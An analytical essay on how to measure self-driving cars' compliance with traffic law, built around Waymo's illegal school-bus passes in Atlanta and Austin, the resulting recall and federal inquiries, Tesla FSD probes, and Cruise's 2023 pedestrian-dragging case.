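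Neither time to collision nor distance headway measures compliance with the law. A car following 5 m behind another at the same speed is not closing the gap, so it has no time to collision. Distance headway would flag that car, but it does not account for speed. A gap of 20 m gives a driver 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h and less than 0.7 seconds at 110 km/h.

To measure compliance, a developer would need to track the violation rate per encounter for each important rule and report it separately for each software version. For school buses, this rate is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of encounters with stopped buses for which someone checked the recording. An outside body should choose which encounters to check, using a source other than the car's own log.

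Checking compliance with common rules after each update would be manageable, since the imaginary fleet meets enough stopped buses in one day to make the check useful. But a regulator would have to require these checks, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not yet require companies to report even their mileage. NHTSA says it can obtain mileage and other relevant information when it investigates further.

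## What investigations of violations have established

An investigation of a single violation can reveal a fault that does not show up in fleet statistics. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. The car came out of a side street and stopped, then turned left across the front of the bus and passed its extended stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of one media report of the incident. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

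The company, a school district and two federal agencies have since published documents that together show in unusual detail how a fleet came to break the same traffic rule repeatedly.

### How a new release broke an old rule

Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting other road users' actions, and by mid-September it had deployed the software widely. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

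Waymo says the feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before. Its engineers had changed how the cars predict traffic, which had the side effect of changing the cars' compliance with school bus law. The fault also involved two conflicting duties, and the car put keeping out of the way above staying stopped. The corrected software no longer does so.

A test that ends once the car has stopped for the school bus would miss this fault, so each run has to continue until the bus retracts its stop arm.

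On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first event that the company attributes to the fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October, its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause. They deployed a correction to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. All of them already had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it put the company's explanation on the public record.

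### Nineteen violations on camera

The Austin Independent School District in Texas used cameras on all 519 of its buses to fine drivers who passed them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo. The district found the violations only when it searched its footage after the Atlanta incident, an officer said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

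By 20 November, Austin ISD had found 19 violations, about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. The district's lawyers listed them in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Five occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

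These five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the letter suggests. The latest of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November, so all five cars may still have had the old software. The violation on 1 December is much stronger evidence, because every car had the update by then. That bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for almost a minute, according to the district in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

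Waymo's explanation may also cover only some of the violations. The recall report links 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations are not among them. Some of these may not have led to citations, but others may have had a different cause. According to FOX 7 Austin, the recordings begin on 19 August, a day before the faulty release and about a month before Waymo had deployed it widely. If cars were already passing buses by then, the release cannot have been the only problem.

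In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that many of the cars in the videos did not visibly stop or even slow down, while the recall report describes cars that were stopping or had stopped. He speculates that Waymo had switched to end-to-end learning and lost an ability its cars used to have. The recall report mentions only the change in prediction, so this remains a guess. His objection is harder to dismiss because anyone can check it against the videos.

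### The remote assistant who answered "No"

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed another Austin bus for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the event from video in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The school bus had stopped on a clear, dry morning with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the software: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth human driver had passed, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the human driver behind it did the same.

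The car first did what the law required, then acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Correcting how the software treats priority vehicles would not have prevented this. An assessor therefore has to treat the remote staff as part of the driving system and measure their errors too. Suppose cars ask for help at one school bus in 50, and assistants answer one request in 100 wrongly. The fleet will then illegally pass one bus in 5,000, even if its software never makes a mistake. One possible safeguard is to make the car keep waiting while it still detects flashing lights, whatever the assistant says.

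The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It later added an incident from 25 March to its inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo refused to suspend its service during school hours. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers were (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). In December he had said that Waymo's cars had a rate of pedestrian injury crashes 12 times lower than that of human drivers (quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

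The figure for pedestrian injuries has little bearing on whether the cars stop for school buses. A comparison with human drivers at school buses is relevant, but it requires the number of violations per encounter for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report includes neither those rates nor Waymo's own.

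Koopman used public data to estimate how Waymo's violation rate in Austin compared with that of all vehicles. Waymo had about 200 cars there and 24 violations by mid-January, or 12 for every 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, which he puts at roughly 1 for every 100 cars. Waymo's rate per car was therefore about 12 times higher, but a robotaxi spends far more time on the road than a private car. If a robotaxi drives 200 miles a day and a private car 35, Waymo's rate per mile was about twice as high. This estimate is rough because it ignores when and where the cars drive, but it gives some reason to doubt that Waymo's cars were better than human drivers around school buses that autumn.

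Koopman also cites the district's finding that about 98% of drivers who received a violation did not receive a second one that semester. He takes this as a sign that people learn from fines. But if only about 1% of drivers get a violation in a semester, nearly all of those who got one would avoid a second even if the fine had no effect. He is more convincing when he points out that a person who committed dozens of these violations would eventually lose their licence. Waymo's cars share their software, so it makes sense to count their violations together.

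The district's demand would have kept Waymo's cars off the road for about eight hours every school day. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as keeping the cars away from scheduled bus stops when buses use them. Such a measure would have been proportionate after the violation on 1 December, because the district knew where and when its buses stopped and Waymo had no public evidence that its correction worked.

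### What each party could see

| Party | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Sensor logs, software versions, remote-assistance records and its own count of buses met | A way to notice buses that its cars had failed to recognise |
| Austin school district | Video of cars illegally passing its buses | The software version, the cause, and any violations outside Austin |
| NHTSA | The power to demand Waymo's records | Its own access to the logs |
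| NTSB | Bus video, and Waymo as a party to the inquiry | The power to order changes |
| The public | The recall report, letters and news videos | The total number of violations and encounters |

In a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the information it lacked. NHTSA wanted to know how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the number needed to calculate a violation rate. For every incident, it requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after, and all video of any remote assistance. Waymo also had to supply a reconstruction showing the path its car had planned and the movements it had predicted for others, with a short explanation of the decision. NHTSA asked about every relevant software change since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days. If Waymo did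 not answer fully, it could have to pay up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

These are the right questions, and they show how much an American regulator can demand once it opens an investigation. But Waymo answers them by searching its own files, which may omit any bus that a car failed to recognise. NHTSA could check the count against the district's records of where its buses were. Koopman notes that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so matching bus positions with the cars' location logs should be feasible.

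The public sees very little of what the regulator receives. The total number of incidents in the school bus case is confidential. In the separate investigation into the collision with a child in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's reply contains NHTSA's questions but not the company's answers, which the agency appears to have withheld.

### Why nobody outside could confirm the fix

American law lets a company deploy a fix without a regulator's approval. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had developed an appropriate fix and whether it planned a recall. By then, the new software had been in every affected car for a week. The recall report mentions "successful validation" but does not describe the tests.

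In early December the school district helped with one test by providing a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for four hours. School Transportation News quotes the district's transport director as saying that two or three more violations followed.

Even a car park session with no violations would have been weak evidence that the software complied with the law. If each car approached a bus every five minutes, the session would have included about 96 approaches, enough to rule out only violation rates above 3%. The faulty software's rate may well have been lower than that. If Waymo's Austin cars met 300 stopped buses a week, 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of 0.5%, and the faulty software would have had a 62% chance of completing 96 approaches without a violation. The car park also had none of the traffic that led the software to misjudge the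 situation, and probably no remote assistant answering under ordinary working conditions.

To show that the correction had reduced the violation rate from 0.5% to below 0.05%, someone would have had to check about 6,000 encounters without finding a violation. At 300 encounters a week, this would have taken 20 weeks in Austin. Waymo could have done it much faster by also checking its cars elsewhere, because only about 200 of the 3,067 recalled cars were in Austin. It could also have run the new software on recordings of the old violations, which would have tested the correction against the known fault but not others. No outsider had the recordings or software to do either.

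A regulator could have required Waymo to release the correction in stages. Some cars would have received the new software first, and an independent reviewer would have checked every encounter they had with a school bus. The other cars would have received the correction later, but they would have stayed away from school buses until then and so would not have broken the rule while waiting.

### Most incidents came after the fix

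On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished updating its cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query, RQ26006, replaces the investigation opened in October 2025 and will also look for the causes of the later incidents. It could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed.

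The violations that Austin made public follow the opposite pattern, with 19 before the update was complete and only five more by mid-January. NHTSA therefore probably knows of many incidents that the public does not, perhaps from Waymo's own files. The agency's summary marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

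Most incidents can occur after a correction even if it helped a great deal. Suppose there were 30 incidents in the ten school weeks before the correction and 40 in the 30 school weeks after it, while a growing fleet encountered twice as many buses a week. Then 57% of the incidents came after the correction, but the violation rate per encounter fell by 78%. NHTSA's statement does establish that the correction did not end the violations. To find out whether the rate fell, the agency needs the encounter counts it requested in December 2025.

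Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If that record is complete, it is fairly good evidence of improvement in Austin. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November, and at the old rate of 1.5 violations a week the district would have recorded about 30. Zero in 20 weeks rules out rates above about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old rate, as long as the cameras and the people reviewing the footage worked as before. The record is much weaker evidence for cities whose buses have no cameras, because a car there can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

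At the end of November, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that moved despite police hand signals to stay stopped (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In the hand-signal failures, as in those at school buses, cars stopped and then moved too early. The causes may be unrelated, but the similarity is a good reason to test other rules that require a car to remain stopped, such as those at railway crossings.

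### Tesla at red lights and near schools

In October 2025, NHTSA also opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software, covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations. The main violations were running red lights and moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. Fourteen of the reports involved a crash or fire. By December the agency had counted 80 violations and sent Tesla a detailed request for information. It later extended the deadline for Tesla's response to February 2026.

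Several of the red-light violations happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where state authorities found that the problem was repeatable. Tesla then took action to correct it there. When a failure is repeatable, investigators can return to the same place with different software or at a different time of day and see what changes. But a correction at one junction does not show that the software handles similar junctions elsewhere.

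Violations by supervised cars are harder to interpret than Waymo's. A driver who brakes when FSD starts to run a red light prevents the violation, and usually nobody outside Tesla hears about it. Reports reach the agency when the driver fails to intervene in time or decides to complain. Eighty reports from 2.9 million cars may therefore be a small fraction of the software's errors. An investigator also has to find out what the driver was doing, because pressing the accelerator can override the system.

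In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a claim that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The claim comes from a petition that is supported by videos of several incidents and covers about 1,000 Cybercabs and Model Ys, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). When NHTSA published the petition, it had not decided whether to open a full investigation.

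Speeding in a school zone is fairly easy to prove once an investigator knows when the lower limit applies. The cause matters more than the number of videos. If the cars misread one faded sign, the fault may be confined to that street. If the software matches the speed of surrounding traffic by design, as Tesla's European version may do within a margin, a few videos would reveal a policy that probably applies in every school zone. NHTSA could tell which explanation is right by asking Tesla what speed limit the car had recorded and what speed it had selected.

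### From one car to the whole fleet

A single well-recorded violation disproves the claim that a system always obeys a rule. If investigators also find the cause, they can predict where else the violation will occur. Waymo's recall report lists the share of vehicles with the defect as 100%, because every car in the recall had run the same faulty release. But the fault led a car to pass a school bus illegally only when the software classified the car as blocking a priority vehicle.

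Neither complaints nor videos from the public can establish how often violations occur, and a lack of complaints from a city is poor evidence that none occurred there. The publicly known violations come from Austin, where the buses have cameras, and from Atlanta, where a video prompted the first investigation. Koopman argues that cities without such cameras probably had violations that nobody recorded. Unrecorded violations are likely wherever Waymo ran the same software and state law imposed the same duty to stop, but an investigator would need recordings from those cities to confirm them.

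Investigators should also be careful about accepting the first cause they find. In Austin, correcting how the system treated priority vehicles left at least one other way for the same violation to happen, through the remote assistant. After a correction, an assessor should therefore measure all violations of the rule, not only those that match the company's explanation.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

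In San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise employees met officials from several agencies. California's DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that employees had intended to let the video "speak for itself" but had internet trouble while playing it. They did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it.

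Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging too. In 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

Because Cruise's account omitted the dragging, the crash appeared to involve only a car that had little chance to avoid a person thrown in front of it. The dragging revealed a serious fault in how the software behaved after a collision, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct it. An investigator who accepted the company's account would have examined the braking and had no reason to look at the pull-over manoeuvre.

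Nothing in the published files shows that Waymo concealed anything in a similar way. But Austin's bus cameras let outsiders compare Waymo's explanation with what its cars did, whereas the DMV initially depended on Cruise for the crucial recording. A regulator can reduce this dependence by specifying which recordings it must receive. NHTSA did this for crashes in its letter to Waymo, which requires video from 30 seconds before contact until the car finally stops. In Cruise's case, that video would have included the dragging.
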